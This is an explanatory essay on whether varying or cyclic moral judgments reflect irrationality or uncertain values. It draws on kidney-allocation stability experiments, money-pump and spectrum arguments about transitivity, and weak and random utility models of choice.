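# Do inconsistent moral judgments show irrationality or uncertain values?

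## What an inconsistent moral judgment is and what could explain it

A moral judgment is a belief that some act or choice is right, wrong, better or worse. People often judge the same case differently on different occasions, and philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about what this variation shows. Some take it as a sign of irrationality, while others think a reasonable person with unsettled values would give the same varying answers.

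In a hypothetical study, a researcher asks Ruth ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant and looks after an elderly parent. Patient B would gain twenty years and has no dependents. These facts are the same each time, but Ruth picks A seven times and B three times.

The example is close to a real experiment. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions and included the same six pairs in every session. They shuffled the order of the patients' features and switched the patients between left and right to make the repeats harder to notice. They measured response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match that person's most frequent answer. Ruth's response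 stability is 70 percent. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, because with two options the more frequent answer always makes up at least half.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Ruth gives different answers to the same question. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments in moral psychology, treats this as the simplest case of unreliable judgment.

Other inconsistencies appear only when someone compares answers to different questions. Suppose Ruth ranks patient A above B, B above a third patient, C, and C above A. Even if she gives the same three answers every time, no single ranking of the patients can fit them all. A general principle can also conflict with a particular judgment, as when she believes that lying is always wrong but approves of a friend's lie.

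Answers can also change with irrelevant features of the question, such as the order of the cases or the wording. In one experiment described in the survey, half the participants read that throwing a switch would result in one person's death, and the other half read that it would result in five people being saved. The outcomes were identical, but the two groups judged differently. According to the survey, the effect of order is probably real for difficult cases, but the evidence is too weak to support the more famous claim that a passing feeling of disgust makes people judge more harshly.

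We can accuse someone of being swayed by an irrelevant feature only if we know which features are irrelevant, and that is partly a moral question. Nobody thinks a patient's claim to a kidney depends on which side of the screen the patient appears on, but moral philosophers still argue over whether it matters that a death results from an act or from a failure to act. Apparent wavering can also turn out to be sensitivity to an irrelevant feature. If the elderly parent happened to be at the top of the list each time Ruth chose A, her answers varied with the layout.

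### Preferences, probabilities and rankings

A moral preference is a person's ranking of options by how right or good they are, as shown by choices or judgments. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, a study of dilemmas about war, uses the term this way and adds that people facing the same problem may rank the solutions differently. Such differences between people are called heterogeneity. Transitivity requires that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Ruth's ten answers cannot violate transitivity because they concern only two patients.

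Choice probability is the chance that a person picks one option over another when asked the same question many times. Ruth chose A seven times out of ten, which gives only a rough estimate of her choice probability. Ten tosses of a fair coin split seven to three, or more lopsidedly, about a third of the time, so nobody could be confident from these answers alone that Ruth favors A.

A choice probability for one person is also easy to confuse with a percentage for a group. If 70 people in 100 pick patient A, all 100 may waver as Ruth does, or 70 may be certain of A and 30 certain of B. Asking each person only once doesn't show which is true. In the kidney experiment, answers to a pair much like Ruth's split 53 to 47, but the average participant gave their own usual answer about 86 percent of the time, so most of the disagreement over that pair was between different people rather than between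 one person's answers.

### Seven explanations

| Explanation | What it holds about Ruth | What it predicts about her ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | She ranks A above B but sometimes misreads the screen or presses the wrong button. | Answers for B are rare, and she takes them back if she gets the chance. They are as common on easy questions as on hard ones. |
| Fixed values applied with error | She has one ranking, with A above B, but weighs the patients imprecisely each time. | She picks A at least half the time. Answers for B fall anywhere in the sequence and become rarer if A's case gets stronger. |
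| Uncertain values | She has not settled how much years of life count against care for a parent, and her ranking varies with the occasion. | Any split is possible. On days when she picks B, her answers to related questions also favor years of life. |
| Change of mind | A new reason or further thought leads her to replace one ranking with another. | One unbroken run of answers for one patient, then an unbroken run for the other. |
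| Constructed preference | She has no ranking of these patients beforehand and forms one while answering. | Her answer follows whatever the wording or layout makes prominent, and may settle with practice. |
| Faulty shortcut | She uses a quick rule that usually serves her values but misfires here. | Her answers stay the same until the cue behind the rule moves, and then they switch. |
| Incomparable options | Neither patient has the better claim and their claims are not equal, so she picks only because she must. | Her answers need not settle on either patient, and she declines to choose if the researcher lets her. |

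The order of Ruth's answers is more informative than the count of seven to three, which rules out very little. Seven answers for A and three for B can fall in 120 orders, and only two of these contain a single switch. If Ruth's three answers for B all came at the end, chance alone would be a poor explanation, since it would produce a single switch only once in 60 tries. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used similar reasoning in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* when they had people judge the same six life-and-death dilemmas three times, about a week apart. They argued that a change someone makes for a reason should normally last, and the changes they observed generally did not.

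Slips are unlikely to account for three answers in ten. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues followed every choice with a window that named the chosen patient and let the participant go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials, even on the pairs that divided people most. If Ruth slipped at that rate, the chance of three or more slips in ten answers would be under one in a thousand. Participants could correct only the mistakes they noticed, but the response times are also evidence against carelessness. On the divisive pairs, answers that went against a participant's usual choice took longer on average than the others (13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair).

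It is much harder to tell fixed values applied with error from uncertain values, because both can produce seven answers for A and three for B, in the same scattered order. On the first account, the three answers for B are mistakes and Ruth's real view is that A should get the kidney, while on the second, all ten answers are sincere. Boerstler and colleagues found that people wavered most when the weights implied by their other choices rated two patients nearly equal. This is hard to explain by slips, which should not depend on how close the patients are, but it fits either of the other two accounts. Telling those two apart requires answers about many pairs of options and a formal model of each account. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe such models as "two different ways to capture uncertainty/variability of behavior."

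Constructed preferences raise a similar difficulty. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people to choose which patients should receive a kidney, over three to five sessions. Participants with steadier answers tended to rely on fewer features of the patients over time. Perhaps they were working out what they cared about, in which case their later answers are the better guide to their values. They may equally have been tired and making less effort. The choices look the same in both cases, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to know people's reasons.

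Researchers can detect a shortcut more easily when they can guess the cue behind it. If Ruth always chose the patient on the left, her seven answers for A would show only that A appeared on the left seven times. Switching the sides at random helps reveal this shortcut. A shortcut can also make a person seem very consistent. Someone who always picks the patient with more dependents will give the same answer every time, whatever else is at stake.

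If the two patients are incomparable, the experiment can't show it, because participants must press one of two buttons. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) compared ways of answering moral dilemmas and found evidence in favor of a format that lets people opt out when they feel conflicted. Ruth didn't have that option. If she had skipped the question all four times, her responses would look less like contradictions and more like indecision.

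The same explanation need not apply to everyone. Keswani and colleagues found signs that preferences changed through different processes in different participants. A single person might also make a mistake once, waver over a close call and later change her mind.

### Consistency and correctness

A person can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. Boerstler and colleagues wrote an artificial rule for allocating kidneys and applied it without error, as a comparison for their participants rather than as a policy proposal. The rule gives the kidney to the patient with more child dependents and breaks ties by alcohol history, then criminal record, then years of life gained. It would therefore choose a patient who has two children and would gain nothing from the transplant over a patient who has one child and would gain twenty years. Ruth may well be a better judge than this rule, even though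 her response stability is 70 percent and the rule's is 100 percent.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, so at least one must be wrong. If patient A should get the kidney, Ruth was wrong three times, and if patient B should, she was wrong seven times. We cannot tell from her answers which patient should get it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compare her position to a disagreement between two equally competent people, except that both judgments are her own. She has no obvious reason to trust one over the other.

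The argument depends on what Ruth's answers mean. With only one kidney, "A should get the kidney" and "B should get the kidney" contradict each other, but "it would be all right to give it to A" is compatible with "it would be all right to give it to B." If the two patients have equal claims, or claims that nobody can compare, Ruth can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday without making a mistake, as long as she doesn't claim each time that the other choice would be wrong.

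### Morals and tastes

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that nobody criticizes the many diners who order pasta one day and pizza the next. But someone who calls capital punishment immoral one day and acceptable the next, with no new reason, can expect to be called inconsistent.

Some of the evidence for this contrast comes from experiments that the social psychologist Tamar Kreps ran with Benoît Monin and describes in a piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants read speakers' arguments on public issues. They thought speakers who appealed to rights and duties were more committed, and held their views more as a matter of morality, than speakers who appealed to costs and benefits. Kreps suggests that a moral stance seems to reveal a speaker's core values, which people expect to last.

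Kreps and other colleagues then studied how people judge a speaker who changes sides. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes their 15 studies, which had nearly 6,000 participants. In one study, nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage for either moral or practical reasons, and later reversed it. Readers judged politicians who had first given moral reasons to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had given practical ones. Even readers who agreed with the new position saw hypocrisy. According to Adams, reporting for the University of Utah, the researchers concluded that people see sticking to one's moral views as "a moral obligation."

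The effect was modest, and it did not appear in some of the 15 studies. In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, the philosopher Kyle Fritz objects that the scenarios often left out the details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering to voters. He argues that a genuine change of mind is not hypocrisy and can be moral progress, as when a woman gives up factory-farmed meat after an ethics course teaches her how the animals suffer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also exempt changes made for good reasons. People seem to expect a moral judgment to stay the same until something relevant changes.

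That expectation makes sense if people treat moral claims as something like claims of fact. "I feel like pasta" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday because it describes the speaker at that moment, but "Capital punishment is wrong" does not seem to work that way. Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, found that people regard ethical statements as more objective than statements about conventions or tastes. In *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016), participants considered ethical statements almost as objective as statements of physical fact, though younger participants considered them less objective than older ones did. In a review of the research, *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) report that people see the views they hold with moral conviction as universally true and give them up less readily under pressure from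 peers or authorities.

What people expect of moral judgments does not establish that these judgments are steadier than tastes, and Ruth's are not very steady. One question is what that shows about her. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong write that people whose judgments change arbitrarily seem to lack underlying values that guide them. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a study of 28 people, favors a kinder reading, that variable choices come from preferences that are uncertain but still transitive. The other question is what a hospital committee, or a computer program built to reflect the values of people like Ruth, should do with her ten answers. It could follow the earlier ones, the later ones, some average or none of them. Keswani and colleagues think the right choice depends on whether she has adopted new values or has merely wavered.

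## Whether rationality requires transitive moral preferences

People rely on transitivity whenever they choose among many options by comparing two at a time. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin, 2014) gives the example of a buyer who test-drives seven cars, keeps the better of each pair and has a winner after six comparisons. A hospital committee could choose which of seven patients gets a kidney in the same way. The method works only if the committee can rule out a patient who loses a comparison. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on which two patients the committee compares first.

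According to *Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz, 2022), almost every philosopher who discusses transitivity accepts it, and economists often call anyone who violates it irrational. Defenders appeal to what can happen to people who act on cyclic preferences and to the meaning of "better".

### The money-pump argument

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves people paying for something they could have kept for free. The loss can be of anything the chooser cares about, so the argument also applies to moral choices. Suppose Ruth firmly ranks patient A above B, B above C and C above A, and the hospital has already assigned a kidney to A, who would gain ten years of life. An administrator offers to reassign it to C. Ruth prefers C to A, so she agrees. He offers to move it to B, and she agrees again because she prefers B to C. He then offers to return it to A, though the delay will shorten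 A's life by a month. Ruth prefers A to B even with that loss, so she agrees. Patient A gets the kidney but loses a month of life, which Ruth could have prevented by keeping the original assignment.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets out the premises behind this reasoning, including that anyone who prefers A to B would give up something, however small, to get A instead of B. Ruth might object that she would never give up even a day of a patient's life. But if she would give up nothing, however small, to get A, it is hard to see in what sense she prefers it to B.

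A more serious objection is that Ruth can look ahead. The administrator has to tell her the whole sequence of offers in advance, because being outwitted by someone who knows more does not show that she is irrational. Ruth can then work out that she would accept the last offer, so moving the kidney from C to B means giving it to A with a month lost. She prefers giving it to C, so she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and loses nothing.

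Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) answer with a different sequence of offers in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The kidney again starts with A, and Ruth gets up to three offers. If she accepts one, she gets no more.

1. Leave the kidney with A, at the cost of a month of A's life.
2. If she refuses that, give it to B.
3. If she refuses again, give it to C.

If Ruth refuses all three offers, A gets the kidney and loses nothing. Ruth reasons backward from the end. At the third offer she would choose C over A, so at the second she is choosing between B and C, and would choose B. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between B and A with a month lost, and she prefers the latter. She knowingly accepts the loss of a month, though three refusals would have given A the kidney without it. An earlier money pump with foresight assumed that the agent would trust her own future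 rationality even after she had acted irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid that assumption, because every choice they expect Ruth to make ends the series.

Ruth could also resolve at the start to refuse every offer. To rule this out, Gustafsson assumes that each choice should depend only on the outcomes still open to her, whatever she planned earlier. If she still prefers C when the third offer comes, sticking to the plan means acting against her preference. If making the plan changed her preference, she has escaped the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which tends to support the case against cycles. She might instead care about keeping to plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, but he admits that his view restricts what people may rationally care about, which a purely formal theory of choice would not do.

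That restriction is harder to accept in moral cases, where the past often matters. If Ruth has promised the kidney to A's family, she has a reason a car buyer would lack for refusing the later offers. Gustafsson could reply that the promise belongs in the description of the options. Ruth would then be comparing "A gets the kidney" with "C gets it and I break my word," and she may never have preferred the second.

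Another response is to refuse to deal with the administrator at all, or to point out that nobody will ever make such offers. Gustafsson replies that whether people are rational can't depend on the situations they happen to face. If Ruth's preferences would force her into an irrational choice in some possible situation, he counts those preferences as irrational in every situation.

Some philosophers doubt that being exploitable proves someone irrational. Rabinowicz questioned this in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the same paper that introduced the earlier pump. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, defends transitivity but agrees with Temkin that being open to a money pump is not enough to make someone irrational. He points to a simpler problem with Ruth's ranking. If she must choose among A, B and C, she thinks each option is worse than another, so her ranking can't guide her even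 if nobody offers her a trade.

### Whether "better than" is transitive by meaning

The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity without mentioning trades, arguing that "better than" is transitive because of what the words mean. Other comparatives seem to work the same way. We know without measuring that if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann is taller than Carl. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) defend the same pattern for every adjective that comes in degrees, such as "flat," "silly" or "beautiful." Suppose a diner calls the soup better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but denies that the soup is better than the dessert. Dorr and colleagues think this sounds bad in much the same way as a contradiction.

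If Broome is right, and Ruth's cyclic judgments are about which outcome is better, at least one of them is false. That alone doesn't make her irrational, since people can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. She would be harder to excuse if she saw the conflict and kept all three.

Temkin replies that Broome may define the words as he likes, but that people also use "better" in a sense that matters more for decisions. In this sense, A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial point of view, to rank A above B once we consider everything relevant to comparing them. This relation is transitive if each outcome has a fixed amount of value that depends only on its own features, for the same reason that "greater than" is transitive among numbers. But different factors may matter in different comparisons. A could then be better than B, and B better than C, on the factors relevant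 to those pairs, while A is worse than C on the factors relevant to comparing A and C.

Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, thinks denying transitivity has an impossible consequence. He constructs combinations of good and bad experiences for which opponents of transitivity must either say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, or reject the idea of goodness altogether.

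### From one death to a billion headaches

The main case against transitivity comes from spectrum arguments. Stuart Rachels devised the first in 1993, prompted by an earlier paper of Temkin's. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a version in which Rachels begins with one year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly milder pain, then 10,000 years of slightly milder pain still, and so on through 26 outcomes to 10<sup>50</sup> years of mild pain. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, but the last seems better than the first.

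Voorhoeve describes a version involving many people, which begins with curing one young person of a terminal illness and ends with curing a very large number of people of something like a headache. The numbers and most of the intermediate harms below are invented for illustration.

| Option | People cured | What each of them would otherwise suffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Death in youth |
| 2 | 10 | Paralysis from the neck down |
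| 3 | 100 | Paralysis of both legs |
| 4 | 1,000 | Loss of a leg |
| 5 | 10,000 | Loss of a foot |
| 6 | 100,000 | A permanent limp |
| 7 | 1 million | A broken leg that heals in a few months |
| 8 | 10 million | A sprained ankle that heals in a month |
| 9 | 100 million | A sore ankle for a few days |
| 10 | 1 billion | A headache for an afternoon |

Ruth can carry out only one option. She prefers option 2, preventing ten people's total paralysis, to option 1, preventing one death. She prefers option 3, preventing a hundred people's legs from being paralyzed, to option 2. At each later step, the harm is somewhat lighter and ten times as many people face it, so she keeps favoring the larger group. (If ten times as many isn't enough for her at some step, a larger number may be.) She therefore ranks option 10 above 9, 9 above 8, and so on down to 1. By transitivity, she should cure a billion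 headaches and let the young person die. If she would rather save the young person, as many people would, her preferences form a cycle.

Temkin used to conclude from such cases that "better than" is not transitive. He now argues only that three attractive claims can't all be true: that a harm can be worse than a slightly heavier one if it affects far more people, that no number of trivial harms outweighs a grave one, and that "better than" is transitive. He is reluctant to give up any of them. Utilitarians who add up everyone's well-being reject the second and accept that enough headaches outweigh a death. Kagan, in *The Costs of Transitivity* (2015), agrees that the claims conflict but would keep transitivity in most of Temkin's cases.

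It isn't clear how many people hold all the conflicting judgments. Temkin has asked thousands of people in lecture audiences about the pain version. He estimates that more than 95 percent prefer a slightly more intense pain to one that lasts several times as long, and that more than 95 percent would accept an extra mosquito bite every month of a very long life to avoid two years of torture. But shows of hands are weak evidence, and he asked about neighboring pains in general without taking people through the steps. For the version with many people, Voorhoeve knows of only one relevant study, in which a minority of respondents held both of the judgments that lead to a cycle.

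Voorhoeve also denies that someone who makes all these judgments must violate transitivity. She may believe that a claim to help counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. A headache then counts against a sore ankle but not against a death. This makes curing a billion headaches when they count a different option from curing them when they don't, so she can rank the first above saving a life and the second below it. The drawback is that her choice between two groups may depend on who else needs help. She might cure billions of people of a very slight impairment rather than 10,000 people of a considerable one, but reverse that choice if saving someone from death were a third option.

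Ruth might even agree that curing the headaches would produce the better outcome, and still refuse to cure them because doing so would disrespect the person who is dying. Voorhoeve finds a view of this kind in the philosopher Frances Kamm's work. In that case, Ruth's choices don't always follow her judgments about which outcome is better, so Broome's argument does not show that her choices must be transitive.

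Gustafsson points out that if any difference between two situations made them different options, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He therefore treats two options as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them. On his view, judging whether a person's moral choices violate transitivity requires first deciding what she may reasonably care about, which is partly a moral question.

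### Two ways to explain the cycle as a mistake

In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) try to find the error behind such cycles. They start from a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Alice wears a device that gives her a constant electric current, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back. Quinn supposes that she can't feel any difference between neighboring notches, but that the pain at 1,000 is so bad that she would return all the money to go back to 0.

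Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that this description contradicts itself. If no step changed how Alice felt, she would feel the same at notch 1,000 as at notch 0. At least one step must make a difference, perhaps by raising the chance that she feels slight discomfort at a given moment from 18 to 19 percent.

Alice might admit this and still think the difference too small to matter beside $10,000. According to Voorhoeve and Binmore, she is then using a shortcut studied by the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein. If one option is better in every respect, she picks it. If two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in the other, she ignores the first respect and decides by the second. She turns to some further rule only if neither of these settles the matter.

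They use an example about job applicants to show how this produces a cycle. In a version with simple numbers, X scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, Y scores 3 and 4, and Z scores 4 and 2. An employer treats scores within one point of each other as similar, and goes by intelligence when the applicants differ clearly in both respects. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z for their greater experience, ignoring the one-point differences in intelligence. But those differences add up to two points between X and Z, so she prefers Z to X.

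The same shortcut could explain Ruth's ranking of the ten options. Neighboring harms look similar, while the numbers of people clearly differ, so she judges by the numbers. When she compares death with a headache, she judges by the severity of the harm.

Voorhoeve and Binmore don't think the shortcut is always irrational, because it saves effort and few everyday choices are arranged to exploit its weakness. When it leads to a cycle, they recommend comparing each option with a distant baseline. Alice might decide that she would need $60,000 to be as well off at notch 0 as at notch 11, and that she would pay $50,000 to stay at notch 0 rather than move to notch 749. She would then rank notch 11 above notch 749. Because every notch gets a single dollar value, the ranking is transitive. Alice can repeat the exercise from another baseline, such as notch 1,000, and if the rankings differ, ask which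 judgments she trusts more.

If Ruth tried this, she could ask how many people in each group would match one death. She may think that some number of broken legs would match a death but no number of sprained ankles would. Transitivity then commits her to saying that no number of sprained ankles could match that number of broken legs. She can avoid the cycle only by accepting a sharp break between two neighboring harms.

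Temkin finds it implausible that any of the judgments about neighboring options is wrong. He doubts that anyone would choose four years of pain at an intensity of 596 over two years at 597. Voorhoeve replies that if the pain dropped by one unit and lasted twice as long at each step, the series would outlast the universe. A series that fits into a human life needs larger steps, and people's judgments about those may be less reliable. He claims that psychological research gives reason to distrust at least one of these judgments, though he doesn't claim to know which one is wrong.

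The similarity explanation is also less plausible for cycles that don't depend on small steps. Muñoz shows that a cycle can arise among just three populations if they are ranked by quality of life when the gap in quality is very large and by total well-being otherwise. Someone who gives cyclic answers about a death, 10,000 considerable impairments and billions of very slight ones probably isn't treating a death and an impairment as nearly the same.

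The economist Robin Hanson, in *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a blog post about Temkin's book, gives a more general reason for doubt. He argues that moral intuition is very noisy, since people's answers vary with their culture, the moment and the wording of the question. Even if the true moral ranking were perfectly transitive, these errors would produce many cycles, and Hanson thinks they would occur at about the rate we see. He compares this to sightings of alien spaceships. If one person in a million who looks at the clouds mistakenly believes they see one, we can't learn from their reports whether one in a billion really does. Since most of our intuitions are transitive, he infers that moral truth is at least mostly transitive too. Error is therefore the best explanation when intuitions about a particular case form a cycle, even if real intransitivity exists somewhere. He concludes that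 policy analysts should go on assuming transitivity.

Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. Suppose Ruth has a transitive ranking of three patients, but gets each comparison wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. Her answers form a cycle if she gets only the comparison between the top and bottom patients wrong, or only that comparison right. The probability of a cycle is therefore *e*(1 − *e*). In the kidney experiment, the average participant departed from their usual answer to one close pair about 14 percent of the time. At that error rate, about 12 percent of such triples would produce a cycle, so we could learn very little about Ruth from a single cycle.

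Hanson's claim about the actual rate of cycles is less secure. He says that ordinary errors would account for the cycles that appear when random people compare random charities, foods or movies, but he cites no study. Spectrum cases are also far from random. If 95 percent of people gave the expected answer to each of the ten comparisons among Ruth's options, at least half would give all ten and so complete the cycle. Random errors at a rate of 14 percent could produce the complete cycle in at most 14 percent of people with transitive rankings, because each of them would have to make at least one mistake. Agreement of 95 percent on every comparison would therefore require either real intransitivity or a mistake that most people share, such as the similarity shortcut. Nobody has shown that people agree so strongly about the individual steps. Asking the same people repeatedly, which is how data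 for statistical tests of transitivity are collected, would help because a cycle caused by random errors should appear only some of the time.

### One person with three values

A cycle can also arise without noise or small differences. Suppose Ruth cares about how many years of life a patient would gain, how many people depend on the patient and how long the patient has waited.

| Patient | Years of life gained | People who depend on the patient | Years on the waiting list |
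|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Ruth favors whichever patient is ahead on most of these values. A beats B on dependents and waiting time, B beats C on years gained and waiting time, and C beats A on years gained and dependents. She could give the same answers every day for a year. Her preferences form a cycle even though each of the three values ranks the patients transitively. The same thing can happen when three people vote on three options, a problem known as Condorcet's paradox.

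Muñoz applies the paradox to a single person's values to correct Temkin. The patients stay the same across comparisons, and each value always counts equally. Transitivity can therefore fail even if an option's value never depends on what we compare it with. It can fail just because value has several dimensions and we combine them in some way other than adding them up.

Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule as a moral principle, because it ignores how far ahead a patient is. If B stood to gain forty years instead of twenty, Ruth would still choose A. She could keep all three values and avoid the cycle by giving them weights. With one point for each year gained, four for each dependent and one for each year of waiting, C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20. The cycle therefore comes from how she combines her values, not from having several. Her method is a poor one if she has any idea how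 much each value matters relative to the others. If she has none, some of the patients may be incomparable for her. Handfield (2013) makes a related suggestion about spectrum cases in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*.

Other rules that produce cycles are less crude. Temkin once considered adding a fireplace to his house. He would rather pay $1,100 for a better fireplace than $800 for a basic one, and he would rather have the basic one than none, but $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace. Muñoz suggests that comfort decides when the costs are fairly close and cost decides when they are far apart. This closely resembles the shortcut that Voorhoeve and Binmore describe, but they treat it as a way of making mistakes, while Muñoz treats it as a possible account of what is valuable. A person's choices could be identical on either interpretation. One sign of which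 is right would be whether she wants to change any of her answers after someone points out the cycle. Tversky's participants typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere. Muñoz leaves open whether any rule that allows cycles is plausible enough to accept on reflection.

### What a transitivity test can establish

Passing a test of transitivity shows only that a person's choices could all have come from one ranking, and that ranking may reflect terrible values. An official who gave every kidney to the richest patient would pass, because a ranking by wealth can't form a cycle. So would someone who followed the artificial rule from the kidney experiment, which puts the number of a patient's children above everything else.

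A failure of transitivity is harder to interpret. A researcher would first have to show that the cycle isn't due to chance and that it remains when the descriptions of the options include everything the person reasonably cares about. What the cycle shows then depends on which view of transitivity is correct. If Broome is right, at least one of the person's judgments about what is better is false. If Gustafsson is right, the person's preferences are irrational as a set, even though each may look reasonable alone. If Temkin's doubts are justified, the person may have made no mistake. None of these arguments settles whether Ruth should let the young person die or reverse one of the nine earlier steps.

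The money-pump argument also applies only to someone who holds all the preferences in the cycle at the same time. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that the person's preferences stay the same throughout the trades. But Ruth's ranking may change from day to day. If she ranked A above B above C on Monday, B above C above A on Tuesday and C above A above B on Wednesday, she would pass the test every day. A researcher who took one comparison from each day could still find a cycle.

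## Noisy choices from fixed values and choices from uncertain values

Ruth's answers vary, so a single cycle in her choices among three kidney patients proves nothing about her values. It could come from one error or from a ranking that changed between questions. Counting cycles in a longer list of answers doesn't help much in telling these explanations apart.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show that counting cycles in someone's choices can be misleading. In their example, two people compare every pair of 102 items, numbered 0 to 101. Each picks the higher number every time except once, so both are one answer away from a perfect ranking. One person picks 0 over 2, which creates a single cycle (2 over 1, 1 over 0, 0 over 2). The other picks 0 over 101, which creates 100 cycles, because every number in between completes one.

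Some researchers instead reject transitivity only if people give cyclic answers more often than coin tosses would. In a companion paper, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the same three authors object that a person who tossed coins would count as transitive under this test. Five patients make ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which only 120 fit a ranking, so the coin tosser would produce at least one cycle about 88 percent of the time.

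A better method is to ask Ruth the same questions many times and estimate her choice probability for each pair. Researchers usually put other questions between the repeats so that people don't answer from memory. They can then check the estimates against the limits that different models place on choice probabilities.

### One ranking, applied with errors

In the weak utility model, Ruth has one fixed ranking and picks the higher-ranked of any two patients at least half the time. Her answers vary because she makes errors. If she ranks A above B above C, then P(A over B), the probability that she picks A over B, is at least 1/2, and so are P(B over C) and P(A over C). The model sets no other limit on her errors, so she can pick the lower-ranked patient 1% of the time for one pair and 49% of the time for another.

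A researcher doesn't know Ruth's ranking in advance, and so tests a condition on the probabilities alone. Its name is weak stochastic transitivity:

If P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2.

The condition must hold whichever patients the letters stand for. When it does, the researcher can rank the patients without a cycle by placing the one Ruth picks more often in each pair above the other. Probabilities therefore fit the weak utility model if and only if they meet the condition.

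This test depends only on which answer a person gives more often, so a choice probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Regenwetter and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute variation to error when a person answers very consistently, but they call a theory unsatisfying if it allows error rates close to 50 percent. If Ruth picks A 51 times and B 49 times, the weak utility model implies that she misapplied her values 49 times.

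A stricter version adds a low limit on the error rate. If the limit is 10 percent, Ruth must pick the higher-ranked patient at least 90 percent of the time in every pair. This version describes someone who knows what she values but occasionally misreads the screen. If her answers fit the weak utility model but not the stricter version, occasional slips can't explain why they vary.

### A ranking that varies

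In the random utility model, Ruth makes no errors. Each of her choices follows a transitive ranking, but the ranking changes from one occasion to another because the options' utilities (scores for how good they are) vary.

Block and Marschak proved in 1960 that the model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings. If no two scores are equal, Ruth's scores for three patients put them in one of six orders on any occasion. Because her scores vary, each order has some probability. Conversely, given the probability of each order, we can choose scores to match, such as 3, 2 and 1 for the top, middle and bottom patients. P(A over B) is the total probability of the three orders that put A above B.

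The word "random" does not imply that Ruth chooses carelessly or that all the rankings are equally likely. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of an academic advisor who lets her student suggest two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches next to the alumni center on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. The student, who knows only what she picked, notices that she chose the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, and the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni center just as often. He begins to doubt her rationality, even though she has been following a single sensible rule.

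The model still limits Ruth's choice probabilities, because transitivity links her answers. Suppose she ranks A above B on 90 days out of 100, and B above C on 90 days out of 100. Each ranking is missing on only 10 days, so both must hold on at least 80. On all of those days she also ranks A above C. P(A over C) must therefore be at least 0.8. In general, it must be at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1, which researchers usually rearrange as follows:

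P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. It too must hold whichever patients the letters stand for, which gives two distinct inequalities for three patients and 20 for five. With up to five options, any choice probabilities that satisfy all the inequalities fit some distribution over rankings. With six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

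### Where the models disagree

Suppose Ruth picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9 and A over C with probability 0.6. All three probabilities are above 1/2, so she fits the weak utility model with the ranking A, B, C. But 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. If her answers came from changing transitive rankings, she would have to pick A over C with probability at least 0.8.

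On the weak utility model, Ruth makes errors 10 percent of the time when she compares neighbors in her ranking and 40 percent of the time when she compares A with C. That would be odd, because A and C are the furthest apart, and participants in the kidney experiment wavered most over patients they seemed to value about equally. The model still permits this because it includes no assumption about which pairs are difficult.

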